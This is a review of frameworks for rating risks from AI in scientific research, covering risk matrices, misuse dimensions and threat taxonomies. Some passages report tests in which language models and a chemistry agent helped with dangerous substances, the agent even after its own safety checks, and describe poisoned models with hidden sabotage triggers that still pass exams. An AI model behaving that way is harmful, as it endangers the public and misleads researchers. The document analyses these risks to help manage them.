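# Stakeholder-based and impact-based frameworks for evaluating risks from AI used in scientific research

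## Risk matrices and the uses of AI in research

Researchers use artificial intelligence to plan chemical syntheses, predict whether a compound is poisonous, design proteins and run laboratory experiments. Some of these uses can hurt people, either because someone misuses the tool or because it fails. A team using a risk evaluation framework lists what could go wrong, rates how severe and how likely each harm is, and uses the ratings to decide what to deal with first. Impact-based frameworks rank risks mainly by the size of their consequences, while stakeholder-based frameworks start from the people and organisations affected. Many frameworks of both types use a risk matrix, a table that assigns a risk level to each combination of likelihood and severity categories.

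### Basic terms

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a flammable solvent, a robot arm, or a model that returns wrong answers. A risk is the possibility that the harm occurs. *Risk Analysis in Impact Analysis* (2023), a guidance note from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, gives the usual account, in which the size of a risk depends on how likely the event is and what its consequences would be.

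Likelihood is the chance that the harm happens within a stated period. Consequences have two parts: severity, which is how bad the harm is for those it reaches, and scope, which is how many people, places or institutions it reaches. For example, an explosion that blinds one technician is high in severity but narrow in scope, while a contaminated reagent that spoils a week's work in four hundred laboratories is low in severity but wide in scope.

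A mitigation is any measure that lowers the likelihood of a harm, such as a lock on the chemical store, or its severity, such as goggles. A stakeholder is a person, group or organisation that the use of an AI system can harm or benefit, or that has a part in controlling the risk. Stakeholders therefore include both the laboratory's safety officer and the family living downwind. Knowledge or tools are dual-use if they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, knowing how a virus escapes the immune system helps a vaccine designer and could help an attacker.

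### What researchers use AI for

In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) sorts the AI systems used in science by their role in research into specialised tools, assistants, agents, and hybrid systems that combine AI with laboratory robots. Their use is growing fast. According to Stanford University's AI Index, which Jedlička cites, AI-related publications in the natural sciences rose by more than a quarter between 2024 and 2025, to about 80,000.

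Specialised tools do one job, such as planning a synthesis or predicting toxicity. A synthesis planner proposes a series of reactions that would produce a target molecule. A medicinal chemist might use one to find a cheaper way to make a drug candidate, but it could also save time for someone making a dangerous substance. The main accident risk is that a chemist in a hurry fails to notice that a proposed step could overheat or give off a toxic gas. Toxicity predictors estimate from a compound's structure whether it will poison people or wildlife. Drug companies use them to drop toxic candidates early, but a malicious user could use them to look for toxic compounds. For an honest user, the risk is that the predictor wrongly classifies a harmful compound as safe.

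AI-enabled biological tools are models trained on biological data for tasks such as designing proteins or predicting the properties of pathogens. The best known, AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of proteins, which once required slow laboratory methods such as X-ray crystallography. A research group might use a related tool to design an enzyme that breaks down plastic. Someone could misuse such tools to help make a toxin or a pathogen more harmful. A designed protein could also cause accidental harm by setting off an unexpected immune reaction in patients.

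Language models are more general, and scientists use them to review literature, write code, analyse data and criticise drafts. A model can put a wrong quantity into a protocol, and readers may miss the error because the prose is fluent. The misuse risk lies in uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with AI than without it. By tutoring a novice, a model may help them do work that used to require a specialist.

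Agents go further and carry out long tasks with less direction. They break a goal into parts and often divide the parts among several cooperating models. Jedlička gives Sakana's AI Scientist, Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin as examples, all supervised by human experts. When such a system controls laboratory equipment, the result is a "self-driving" laboratory, which might test hundreds of battery electrolytes over a weekend. Its mistakes can have physical consequences, even when nobody is in the room. An intruder with a stolen password would be able to operate the equipment as well as get advice from the system.

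The boundaries between these kinds of system are shifting. Jedlička places assistants and agents on a continuum of autonomy and notes that several products sold as research assistants already act partly as agents. A laboratory's risk rating for its chatbot from last year may therefore not apply to the system its staff use now.

### The Australian government's matrix

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets policy for the national government's use of AI, publishes a complete worked method for rating AI risks. The agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI* provides a matrix of five likelihood categories by five consequence categories, where "consequence" covers both severity and scope. Its *Risk consequence rating advice* gives the percentages for the likelihood categories.

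| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (91% and above) | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Likely (61–90%) | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Possible (31–60%) | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (5–30%) | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Rare (less than 5%) | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

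The same 25 cells appear in the agency's *3. Threshold assessment*, part of a draft that volunteer agencies piloted between September and November 2024. The agency published the version now in force, the AI impact assessment tool, on 1 December 2025. Its matrix is in a fillable Word template, and real assessments should use the cells and likelihood bands from that template, since the ones printed here date from the pilot.

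The procedure around the grid did change. In the pilot, teams rated each risk after allowing for safeguards that were "planned or in place", so a promised safeguard could bring a use's rating down to low and end the assessment. Under the agency's *3. Inherent risk assessment*, teams now start by rating inherent risk, the level with only standard controls in place, and end by rating residual risk, the level left after new safeguards. This order is better because a reviewer can see how much a low final rating depends on unproven safeguards. The agency also cut the list of risks from nine to eight, dropping a separate question about AI's influence on decisions.

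The agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) makes the assessment compulsory for AI uses that meet its criteria, one of which is that use, misuse or failure could cause more than insignificant harm. Departments have until 15 December 2026 to comply. The policy's reach into science is limited. It binds non-corporate Commonwealth entities, except defence and the intelligence agencies, but only encourages corporate entities, including the national science agency, CSIRO, to follow it.

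### Rating one use, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a government laboratory is looking for a safer weedkiller. A toxicity predictor scores several thousand compounds, chemists discard those that score badly, and ten of the remaining compounds go to outdoor trials each year. The hazard is that the predictor rates a harmful compound as safe, and the compound then reaches the trial workers and a nearby stream.

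The team first identifies the relevant category among the agency's eight, which is harm to individuals, communities, groups, businesses or the environment. Several of the others concern public services, such as their accessibility or the stereotyping of communities, and have little bearing on a chemistry laboratory.

The team then rates the consequence. In the agency's *Risk consequence guidance table*, a moderate harm has noticeable negative effects on the public or causes obvious environmental damage such as pollution, while a major harm involves significant public harm with "potentially lasting damage". The polluted stream is moderate. A single worker's permanent nerve damage is harder to rate, because lasting damage suggests major but an isolated incident suggests minor. Each description combines severity with scope, and this injury is severe but limited to one person. The team might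 split between moderate and major.

For likelihood, suppose past tests indicate that 2% of the compounds the model passes would injure someone in a trial. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one injury among ten compounds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, which counts as "unlikely". In that row, moderate and major both give a medium rating, so the team's disagreement doesn't affect the result.

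The answer is less solid than it looks. The agency's likelihood descriptions refer to "the foreseeable future", which could mean one year of trials or three. A careless team might also rate a single compound instead of the whole programme. The grid then gives these results:

| What the team counts | Chance of harm | Likelihood category | If moderate | If major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One compound | 2% | Rare | Low | Medium |
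| One year, ten compounds | 18% | Unlikely | Medium | Medium |
| Three years, thirty compounds | 45% | Possible | Medium | High |

The same facts can support any of the three levels, but two of the agency's rules narrow the choice. The rating must reflect the intended scope of the use, so the team cannot count one compound at a time, and a team that is uncertain or divided must choose the higher rating. If three years is a fair reading of "the foreseeable future", this team should choose the "high" rating.

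The highest rating in any category becomes the rating for the whole use. If every category is rated low, the Digital Transformation Agency lets an approving officer end the assessment there. Even one medium rating requires the full assessment, which covers fairness, reliability, privacy and other matters. A high rating also requires review by a governance body, under the agency's *12. Use case review and next steps*.

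As a mitigation, the laboratory could test every surviving compound on living cells before the outdoor trials. If the test catches nine in ten of the model's misses, the chance of an injury in one year falls from about 18% to about 2%. But if the consequence is major, the residual rating is still medium, because "unlikely" and "rare" share a level in that column. Giving the same rating to risks that differ ninefold is one of several mathematical faults of matrices.

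The agency also asks teams to consider malicious use. If someone copied the predictor to search for poisons, the consequence could be severe. The matrix rates a severe consequence as medium risk if it is "rare" and high risk if it is "unlikely", so the rating depends on whether the chance is above or below 5%. The laboratory has test data on the model's errors but no comparable data on how likely someone is to steal the model and misuse it.

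### Where the method came from

Risk matrices grew out of American military engineering. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882A* (1977), a standard for keeping weapons and equipment from injuring their users, treated the severity and probability of hazards as separate parts of risk assessment. The next edition, in 1984, included a matrix of five probability levels by four severity levels. The standard is still in use, and its current edition dates from 2012 and was last changed in September 2023, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on defence purchasing.

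The military and Australian matrices both rate the gravest harm at the lowest likelihood as medium, but their definitions of the lowest likelihood are very different. In the military standard, "improbable" has meant less than one chance in a million over the life of an item, a figure that a committee took from munitions work, where it seemed unattainable. In the Australian pilot, "rare" means anything under one in twenty. The two scales do not measure quite the same thing, but the Australian ceiling is 50,000 times higher. A severe accident with a 4% chance of happening would get the same medium rating as one that weapons engineers would expect almost never to see. The worst outcomes from research uses of AI are mostly improbable, so the lowest-likelihood row has to cover nearly all the risks that matter.

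Failure mode and effects analysis has similar roots. The US military issued a procedure for it in 1949, and car makers and hospitals later adopted it. Engineers go through a system part by part, write down each way the part could fail and what would follow, and rate every failure on three scales, usually from 1 to 10. Severity and occurrence correspond to the two axes of a risk matrix. The third scale, detection, rates the chance that someone would catch the failure in time, with 10 meaning almost no chance. Traditionally, engineers multiply the three numbers and start with the failure that has the largest product.

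How easily a failure can be detected matters a good deal for AI in research. Everyone notices when a jammed robot arm stops an experiment, but a false "safe" from a toxicity predictor looks the same as a true one until someone falls ill. If the two failures were equally likely and equally harmful, a risk matrix would put them in the same cell. Failure mode and effects analysis would rank the second much higher because it also scores how hard a failure is to detect. Later frameworks have added more scales, up to the seven dimensions that He and colleagues propose for the misuse of AI in science.

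### Starting from impacts or from people

A framework must also specify whose harm counts. *Purpose of the Toolkit*, from the British government's digital service (GDS), defines a risk as an uncertain future event that "affects your objectives". Under that definition, the organisation doing the assessment is the one at risk, and an injury to a bystander counts only to the extent that it interferes with the organisation's objectives. Impact-based and stakeholder-based frameworks can both correct this, in different ways.

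An impact-based framework identifies the kinds of harm that could follow and estimates how large each would be. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire for government departments, is close to this type. Its impact section covers areas including rights and freedoms, equality, privacy, health and economic interests. For the weedkiller programme, this approach gives one total for health and another for the environment, which the laboratory can compare with the totals for its other projects.

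A stakeholder-based framework would list the trial workers, the people who fish in the stream, the laboratory's own staff, and the farmers who want the product, then rate the harm to each group. The workers would stand out because they face most of the danger and have the least say in which compounds reach the field. The ratings would also suggest different mitigations, such as protective clothing and regular health checks, though these would not reduce harm to the stream.

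Impact-based frameworks that total the harm can overlook a grave harm to a few people because the average is small, and a team that never lists the people affected may miss some harms altogether. Stakeholder lists have no natural end and are least useful for the largest dangers. In an epidemic, everyone is a stakeholder, so naming the groups does little to help a team decide which risk to tackle first.

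Many frameworks mix the two approaches, including the Australian tool. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), teams map the people affected, directly and indirectly, before they rate anything, and consider those people's perspectives when choosing likelihood and consequence. They give each category of harm one rating, rather than a separate rating for each group. In the weedkiller case, the map would include the trial workers, but they would share a single rating with the stream.

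## The dimensions proposed for judging AI misuse in science

The Australian matrix rates likelihood and consequence, while He, Feng and colleagues (2023) propose seven dimensions in *Control Risk for Potential Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in Science*. The team, from two universities and Microsoft Research, first released the paper in December 2023 and later retitled it *Controlling Risks of AI in Chemical Science with Agents*. Most of the paper covers chemistry demonstrations and SciGuard, a system for controlling the misuse of scientific models. The dimensions take up only a short appendix, but they include factors that a matrix leaves out, such as how well people understand a risk and how much AI adds to an existing danger.

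He et al. give two reasons for treating science separately. Misuse can directly harm people and the environment, and language models give non-experts access to risky information. They add that harm depends on context. A compound toxic to humans may be useful for pest control or pain relief, and a compound may damage an ecosystem even if it is harmless to humans.

### Nine types of risk

He and colleagues use "misuse" broadly, to include honest mistakes as well as deliberate abuse. They describe nine types of risk:

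| Risk type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Harmful substances | A model that designs molecules proposes one that is toxic, carcinogenic or bad for the environment |
| Repurposing for harmful use | A model for finding new uses of existing drugs suggests a harmful use of a common substance |
| Bypassing regulations | A model with no real grasp of the law proposes an experiment, substance or method that breaks it |
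| Unexpected effects | A user trusts the model too much and overlooks a side effect or a dangerous by-product |
| Misinformation | A model invents false claims, or someone uses it to write them, for example to sell health supplements |
| Inaccuracy | Wrong results waste research money and mislead later studies |
| Intellectual property | A model reproduces something close to a protected work or uses proprietary data without permission |
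| Privacy | A model exposes medical or genetic data, or helps someone identify anonymous patients |
| Bias and discrimination | Unrepresentative data skew the findings in favour of some groups |

The types overlap, as He and colleagues acknowledge. If a language model invents a safe dose for a drug, the dose is an inaccuracy. It becomes misinformation when someone publishes it, and an unexpected effect when a patient takes it. A team that listed each type separately in a risk register could count the same harm three times.

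Severity also varies widely within a type. Under inaccuracy, the paper covers both wasted research effort and a New Zealand supermarket's meal planner that suggested a recipe producing a poisonous gas. No single severity rating would suit both, so a team needs to rate specific scenarios rather than whole types.

### The seven dimensions

**Scope** is the extent to which a risk can affect society. He and colleagues contrast the misuse of biological and chemical models, which can threaten public health, with generated content that infringes someone's intellectual property.

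**Impact of occurrence** is the severity of the consequences once misuse has happened, from minor inconvenience to catastrophe, whereas "occurrence" in failure mode and effects analysis rates how often a failure happens. For example, a model that predicts chemical reactions might return a faulty result that matters little, or it might help someone evade the controls on a dangerous substance. The paper describes the second outcome as a threat to public health, which also involves scope. A team that wants to rate severity and scope separately would have to define the boundary between them itself.

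**Associated AI models** are the kinds of model that make the misuse possible. He and colleagues consider a risk less likely if it requires a highly specialised or advanced model, and they advise particular care with models open to the public. Teams would need to revisit their judgement of likelihood often, since a model that only a few laboratories can run one year may be free to download the next.

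**Stakeholders** are the people and organisations that could be affected by misuse, including scientists who rely on AI, companies that build it into products, and the general public. This definition leaves out those who can reduce a risk without being exposed to it, such as a chemical supplier that checks its customers.

**Detectability** is the ability to recognise misuse. Content filters, audits and software that looks for unusual activity can all improve it.

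**Awareness** is how well scientists, policymakers and the public understand a kind of risk. Low awareness makes a risk worse because people who don't know that language models invent facts have no reason to check what the models tell them. Awareness differs from detectability, which concerns particular cases, so an auditor who knows all about falsified data may still fail to spot an instance of it.

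**Enhancement by AI** is how much AI worsens an existing danger, such as by speeding up the development of a harmful agent or automating the theft of private data. It is similar to uplift but broader, because it covers increases in the size of a harm as well as in a person's ability to cause it.

None of the seven dimensions measures likelihood directly. It is covered mainly by the associated models, which determine who can get a suitable tool, and by enhancement, which reflects how much easier the tool makes the job. Detectability and awareness are also somewhat relevant, because people who expect to get caught may not try. But a team could work through all seven dimensions without asking how many people want to cause the harm, or whether they could carry out the steps that AI doesn't help with.

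He and colleagues offer a checklist, with no scales, scores or rule for combining the dimensions. A team could build a matrix from it, but would have to write the categories itself. It would also have to account for the fact that risk rises with greater scope or enhancement and falls with greater detectability or awareness. Stakeholders and associated models are lists with no obvious high or low end.

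### Applying the checklist to two risks

In one hypothetical case, a malicious user gets a molecule-designing model to propose a highly toxic compound. In another, a company's chemists use a synthesis planner that reproduces a patented process, and the company sells the product without a licence. All the judgements in this table are illustrative, because He and colleagues do not rate either case.

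| Dimension | Toxic compound (illustrative judgement) | Patent breach (illustrative judgement) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | From one person to a whole district, depending on how the user acts | Two companies and perhaps their customers |
| Impact of occurrence | Death or permanent injury | Legal costs, damages and a withdrawn product |
| Associated AI models | Molecule generators and toxicity predictors, some of them free to use | Synthesis planners in everyday use |
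| Stakeholders | Possible victims, the crews who treat them, the model's developers | The patent holder, the company and its chemists |
| Detectability | Low, because the request resembles ordinary safety research | Low at first, but high once the product is on sale |
| Awareness | High among arms control experts, lower among chemists | High among company lawyers, lower among chemists |
| Enhancement by AI | Uncertain, because the user still has to make the compound | Moderate, because chemists can now copy a process without knowing it |

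The checklist shows that the two cases differ in how easily misuse can be detected. A patent holder has a financial reason to look for copying and can examine products on the market. With the toxic compound, there may be nothing to find until someone is hurt. The comparison also suggests different mitigations, such as a patent search before production in the patent case and tighter control over access to the model in the toxic compound case.

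The checklist can't rank the two risks. Suppose the team uses the Australian grid and rates the toxic compound as severe and the patent breach, which has a 40% chance of happening, as minor. The two risks tie at medium if the chance of a successful poisoning is below 5%, and the compound ranks higher if the chance is above that. The seven dimensions give only indirect clues about whether the chance is above or below 5%.

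### What the chemistry demonstrations show

He and colleagues support their case with tests of existing chemistry models. They took 166,018 compounds with official hazard labels from PubChem, a public database, and ran those in nine categories of serious toxicity through a published synthesis planner. The planner scores each proposed route from 0 to 1, with higher scores for routes more likely to produce the target. More than 1,400 toxic substances, including several chemical weapons, had a route that scored above 0.8. The nine categories contain between 9,200 and 24,600 different compounds, depending on how much they overlap, so these substances make up roughly 6% to 15% of the compounds tested.

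These scores are the planner's own estimates. He et al. checked two example routes against research papers and textbooks but did not test them in a laboratory. The match with published chemistry makes the routes more credible, but it also means some of the knowledge was already available, so the uplift from AI may be smaller than the scores suggest.

A second test used a public toxicity predictor. The team ranked the compounds by predicted toxicity and calculated an enrichment factor, which compares the top of the ranking with the list as a whole:

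Enrichment factor = (toxic share of the top-ranked compounds) ÷ (toxic share of all compounds)

A factor of 1 is no better than picking at random. The highest factor in the test was 22. If 1% of the compounds on the list were toxic in a given way, a factor of 22 would mean 22 such compounds in every 100 at the top of the ranking, instead of one.

The test shows that the predictor can find toxic compounds, which is what its developers built it to do. It is weaker evidence about misuse, because every compound on the list already had a public hazard label, and anyone could have sorted the list by those labels without AI. Using the predictor on unlabelled compounds would be more worrying, but the test did not include any.

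He et al. also asked language models and a chemistry agent for help with making dangerous substances. Some models gave detailed answers, and the agent helped even after running its own safety checks. The language models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which date from 2023, so the results are a poor guide to how current models would respond.

The demonstrations are strong evidence of severity because the hazard categories include substances that are fatal if swallowed or inhaled. The scope of the harm is less clear, since it depends on the amount of the substance and how it reaches people.

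The tests show only one thing about likelihood, which is that a malicious person could get a plausible answer from tools available at the time. They don't show how many people would try, whether those people could obtain the materials and do the laboratory work, or whether someone would stop them first. They also don't measure uplift, which would require comparing people who have the tool with people who don't.

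*SciHazard* (2026), a test of scientific misuse across 12 disciplines, goes further than earlier work in scoring the harm itself. It uses an AI agent to score the separate parts of the harm in a model's answers. Its scores were 90% more consistent with experts' than those of the best earlier method, but this relative gain doesn't show how closely its scores match the experts'. Harm scores were over 32% higher for agents that can carry out in-depth research. Such scores could supply part of the missing scale for impact, but they don't measure how likely someone is to act on an answer.

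### Sorting risks by intent, domain and what they harm

*Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) classifies the risks of scientific agents by user intent, scientific domain and environmental impact. Under user intent, it separates malicious requests, whether open or disguised, from unintended consequences. Scientific domain covers chemical, biological, radiological, physical and informational risks, plus those from emerging technologies. Environmental impact includes effects on the natural environment and human health, as well as social and economic harms such as lost jobs.

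Intent is the heading that adds most to He and colleagues' scheme. Suppose an agent's experiment releases a toxic gas. The domain is chemical and the harm is to human health, whether the user wanted the gas or the agent overlooked a by-product. But the two cases need very different remedies, since an on-screen warning would help an honest chemist but wouldn't stop a malicious one. He and colleagues discuss both kinds of case, but none of their seven dimensions distinguishes between them.

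*SafeScientist* (2025) uses similar categories of intent and adds one for risks that are part of the task itself. Work with radioactive material, for instance, is dangerous even if the user means well and the agent makes no mistakes.

"Environmental impact" in this scheme does not measure the size of an impact, so a mild rash and a mass poisoning both count as harm to human health. Tang and colleagues don't rate any of their categories for severity or likelihood, and they note that a risk can belong to more than one. A team could use their categories to search for risks and then apply the seven dimensions to each one.

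The risk categories differ between the preprint and the journal version, so anyone who uses them should record which version they used. *Risks of AI scientists* (2025), the version in *Nature Communications*, groups chemical, biological, radiological and physical risks together as natural science risks. It moves advanced nanomaterials, an example of emerging technology in the preprint, to chemical risks. It also claims that unintended safety problems will become more common and harder to detect as AI systems grow more intelligent, but gives no estimate of the increase.

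*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google agent that proposes research hypotheses. One sentence in its supplementary note on safety mentions frameworks that map risks by user intent, domain and broader impact. The paper doesn't use these dimensions to rate anything.

They describe practical safeguards instead. Co-Scientist screens every research goal, rejects those that seem unsafe, and then reviews each hypothesis separately, since a safe goal can still lead to a dangerous idea. Gottweis and colleagues used 1,200 adversarial examples in 40 topic areas to test how well the system recognises unsafe goals. Applying the classification to this test and reporting the results by intent would show whether the screening catches disguised requests as reliably as open ones, whereas a single overall figure could hide a large gap.

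### When the scientist is the target

The schemes so far mostly treat the user as the source of the danger. In Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick's *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026), the scientist using the model is often the victim. The three researchers, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, list eight threats to scientific language models, divided by the stage at which they arise:

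| Stage | Threat | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Scientific narrative manipulation | The model describes compounds that don't exist |
| Use | Data confidentiality breach | The model reveals patient records or unpublished results |
| Use | Ethical compliance evasion | A user gets the model to give unsafe laboratory advice |
| Use | Computational resource disruption | An attacker overloads a shared supercomputer |
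| Training | Experimental data corruption | Someone adds invented clinical trial results to the training data |
| Training | Embedded scientific bias | A hidden trigger makes the model sabotage certain experiments |
| Training | Literature retrieval distortion | Someone plants false findings in a database that the model searches |
| Training | Research pipeline manipulation | An attacker distributes a model file containing malicious code |

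Some of these match He and colleagues' types under other names. Data confidentiality breach, for example, largely overlaps with privacy. Sabotage of models and computers is mostly new, and it adds stakeholders a laboratory might overlook, such as database curators and other users of a shared supercomputer.

The lists use similar terms for different things, which could confuse teams that merge them. "Bias" in He and colleagues' list means findings that favour some groups of people, whereas "embedded scientific bias" here means a hidden instruction that an attacker has planted. The division by stage can also mislead. Chaturvedi and colleagues put literature retrieval distortion under training, but a model consults its databases while in use. False findings can therefore reach it long after training ends, and a laboratory that checked its model only before installing it would miss them.

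The taxonomy's most useful evidence concerns detectability. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe a study in *Nature Medicine* in which false medical information made up 0.001% of a model's training data. This was enough to make the model produce harmful content, but the model still passed standard medical exams. A hospital laboratory that relied on exam results to detect tampering would therefore trust its model far too much.

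Chaturvedi and colleagues do not rate the eight threats for severity or likelihood, and there is little data for doing so. They report that there are almost no tests of attacks that exhaust scientific computing resources, and no established test of how well biomedical models withstand false material in the databases they search.

### Everyday risks in a research organisation

Many researchers use AI mainly to write code and documents, and their employers worry about more ordinary problems. The *GenAI Risk Assessment Template* is a short form for such uses, produced by Britain's Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), which runs large research facilities. Nikhef, the Dutch institute for subatomic physics, hosts a copy.

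STFC's *GenAI Risk Management*, a set of slides from 2025, reports that the council's Scientific Computing Department was worried about its intellectual property leaking out, other people's coming in, and staff sharing personal or sensitive data. The department surveyed its 311 members about their use of AI, and 65 replied. Under its plan, group leaders write the risk assessments and more senior managers approve them.

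Staff use the *GenAI Risk Assessment Template* to record the classification of their data, any personal information in it, and any licensing issues. They also explain how they will review AI-written code, test the results and document what the AI produced. One section covers code that reproduces licensed material, which could put a research group in breach of a licence when it publishes. Staff then rate each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and multiply the two ratings to place the risk in one of five levels, from low to severe.

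The form also has examples of each risk level, and these can contradict the scores. Any use of personal data is listed as critical, the second-highest level. But a team that rated a leak of personal data as 2 for likelihood and 4 for impact would get a score of 8, which is medium. The form has no rule for choosing between the two levels.

The examples work especially badly for dangerous science. A use is low risk if staff don't use the model in a live service or share information from one. A chemist who used public data to design toxic molecules on an office computer would fit that description. The suggested risk types are security, ethics, operations and compliance, and security refers to vulnerable code, so nothing on the form would prompt the chemist to consider what the molecules could do. The form is a reasonable tool for licensing and data protection, but a laboratory working with hazardous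 materials would need something else alongside it.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) applies similar 1-to-5 scales to an AI agent that does online research, and gives a reason for each score. For example, the risk from an insufficiently capable language model scores 4 for both impact and likelihood, partly because studies have found that weaker models make more errors. Reviewers who disagree with a score can therefore challenge the reasoning behind it.

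The same framework sets relevance thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. If a risk must meet both, one that scores 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood is excluded. That may be acceptable for an agent that only searches the web, but a laboratory that used the same thresholds for a molecule-designing model could exclude its most serious risks.

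## Rating severity and scope

A team that wants to use He and colleagues' dimensions of scope and impact to rate misuse has to build its own consequence scale. It has to decide which kinds of harm to count, where to set the boundaries between categories, and how far apart the steps should be.

### Building a consequence scale

Rating severity starts with listing the kinds of harm, because a harm missing from the list won't be rated. *A guide for policy-makers* (2024), from the International Science Council, whose members include scientific unions and academies, has a checklist covering wellbeing, the economy, the environment, geopolitics and the technology itself. One item is whether a system could compromise research integrity or reduce trust in science. The council advises users to examine every item without prioritizing any. A team that follows this advice is less likely to miss a harm,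 but it still has to decide which harms are worse.

A laboratory might write a scale like this one, which is illustrative:

| Level | Deaths | Economic loss | Damage to the scientific record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Under $10 million | One laboratory has to repeat its work |
| 2 | 1–9 | $10 million to $100 million | A field spends years on a false lead |
| 3 | 10–99 | $100 million to $1 billion | Researchers stop trusting a whole discipline's results |
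| 4 | 100–999 | $1 billion to $10 billion | – |
| 5 | 1,000 or more | Over $10 billion | – |

Each row treats different harms as equally bad. Ten deaths are in the same row as a loss of $100 million, which implies $10 million per death. A team that disagrees with that figure would need to change the boundaries between levels. The last column stops at level 3 because this imaginary team decided that lost knowledge alone is never as bad as a hundred deaths. If a false finding kills patients, the team would rate it under deaths. Environmental damage and violations of rights have no obvious unit, so the team would need to describe each level in words.

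The scale uses tenfold steps, so it separates an accident that kills five people from one that kills fifty. Five equal steps up to 10,000 deaths would put every accident with fewer than 2,000 deaths in the bottom category, which would not help a laboratory. The drawback of tenfold steps is that the level numbers understate differences in deaths. A level 5 accident kills at least a hundred times as many people as a level 2 accident.

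Worded scales are ordinal, so their steps have an order but no fixed distance between them. Clingendael, a Dutch institute of international relations, used one to rate harm to European society. Its levels rise from regular conflict between groups in some EU member states, to the same conflict in nearly all of them, to large, violent protests in some. The first step up widens the scope, and the second raises the severity. Several days of violence in some countries therefore rank above regular conflict in nearly all of them. That judgement may be right, but someone using the scale could easily apply it without noticing.

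### Whether the harm can be undone

Under the United Nations *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), companies judge the severity of a harm by its "scale, scope and irremediable character". The laboratory's rating scale lacks the last of these factors. A harm is irremediable if nothing can restore the people affected to their earlier position or an equivalent one. Most risk matrices use "severity" for what the Principles call scale, so the term is broader in human rights work.

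The test helps with the weedkiller programme, where a worker's permanent nerve damage fell between moderate and major under the Australian descriptions. The injury is grave and irremediable, but its scope is small. The polluted stream affects more people, but if the fish return within two seasons, most of the harm is temporary. The Principles have no formula for combining the three factors, but a team that recorded all of them would have good reason to protect the workers first.

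Companies should address all the harm they cause. If they can't do it all at once, under Principle 24 they should start with the most severe impacts and those that delay would make irremediable. A fairly mild harm can therefore gain priority if the time to fix it is running out.

The United Nations also treats severity as relative to the other impacts a company has identified. This works well for a priority list, since even a very safe laboratory has some risk to address first. But the ratings can't be used to compare laboratories, because one laboratory's most severe risk might be trivial at another. A regulator who wanted to set a limit would need an absolute scale.

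### The Council of Europe's method for AI

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) adapts the human rights test to AI. The Council is an intergovernmental human rights organisation, separate from the European Union, and its guidance is not legally binding. Teams using HUDERIA rate the severity of each potential harm by its scale, scope and reversibility, and then rate its probability.

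To rate scale, teams consider who would suffer most from an event. A solvent vapour leak that gives most staff a headache could be much more serious for someone with asthma.

Scope covers how many people are harmed and how long the harm lasts, including harm to people in the future. The Council of Europe also uses the term "level of exposure" for the share of a group that is harmed. If a weedkiller injures nine of ten trial workers and nine of a thousand anglers, a scale based only on the number of people harmed would give both groups the same rating, even though the level of exposure is 90% for the workers and 0.9% for the anglers.

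Reversibility depends on how much effort it would take to restore people to a similar position, which can vary between groups. If the weedkiller ruins a season's crop, a farmer with savings may recover within a year, while a tenant farmer may lose the farm.

HUDERIA lets teams choose how to combine these ratings, such as with a formula, a matrix or a set of rules. The Council of Europe suggests that any method could account for both grave harm to a few people and mild harm to many. This flexibility suits many kinds of organisation, but two teams could follow the guidance and produce different priority lists from the same facts.

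HUDERIA directs teams to consider relative probability as well as severity when they have to choose what to mitigate first. Principle 24 mentions only severity and the effects of delay. The two methods could therefore give different priority to a very grave but unlikely misuse of a scientific model.

HUDERIA assesses harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it doesn't cover every harm that AI can cause in science. If an AI system produced a false result that misled only astronomers, the damage to the scientific record would probably not count. A laboratory could add damage to the scientific record as a separate category.

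### Numerical definitions of severe harm

Companies that build the most advanced AI models need an absolute definition of severe harm to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a numerical threshold for severe harm, and the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower one. OpenAI published the second document on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and EU rules, according to its announcement (OpenAI, 2026). The EU rules are those for the most capable general-purpose models in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

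| Document | Harm to people | Economic harm | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 (OpenAI) | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | To get the closest tracking, a risk must also meet four other criteria |
| Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 (OpenAI) | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or losses | The harm arises from a single incident |
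| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 (Samwald and colleagues) | Company sets its own criteria | Company sets its own criteria | The company must justify its criteria |

An accident that killed 300 people would be severe under OpenAI's newer document but not under its older one. OpenAI acknowledges that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. The older document's higher threshold is meant to keep attention on the worst risks, while the newer document's lower threshold is for legal compliance. Anyone who calls a risk "severe" under OpenAI's rules should specify which document they mean.

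The implied trade-off between lives and money also differs. The Preparedness Framework treats hundreds of billions of dollars in losses as equal in severity to thousands of people killed or gravely injured, which is roughly $100 million per person. The newer document treats $1 billion as equal to 50 deaths, or $20 million per death. OpenAI doesn't present either figure as the value of a life, but any scale that rates both deaths and financial losses implies such a figure.

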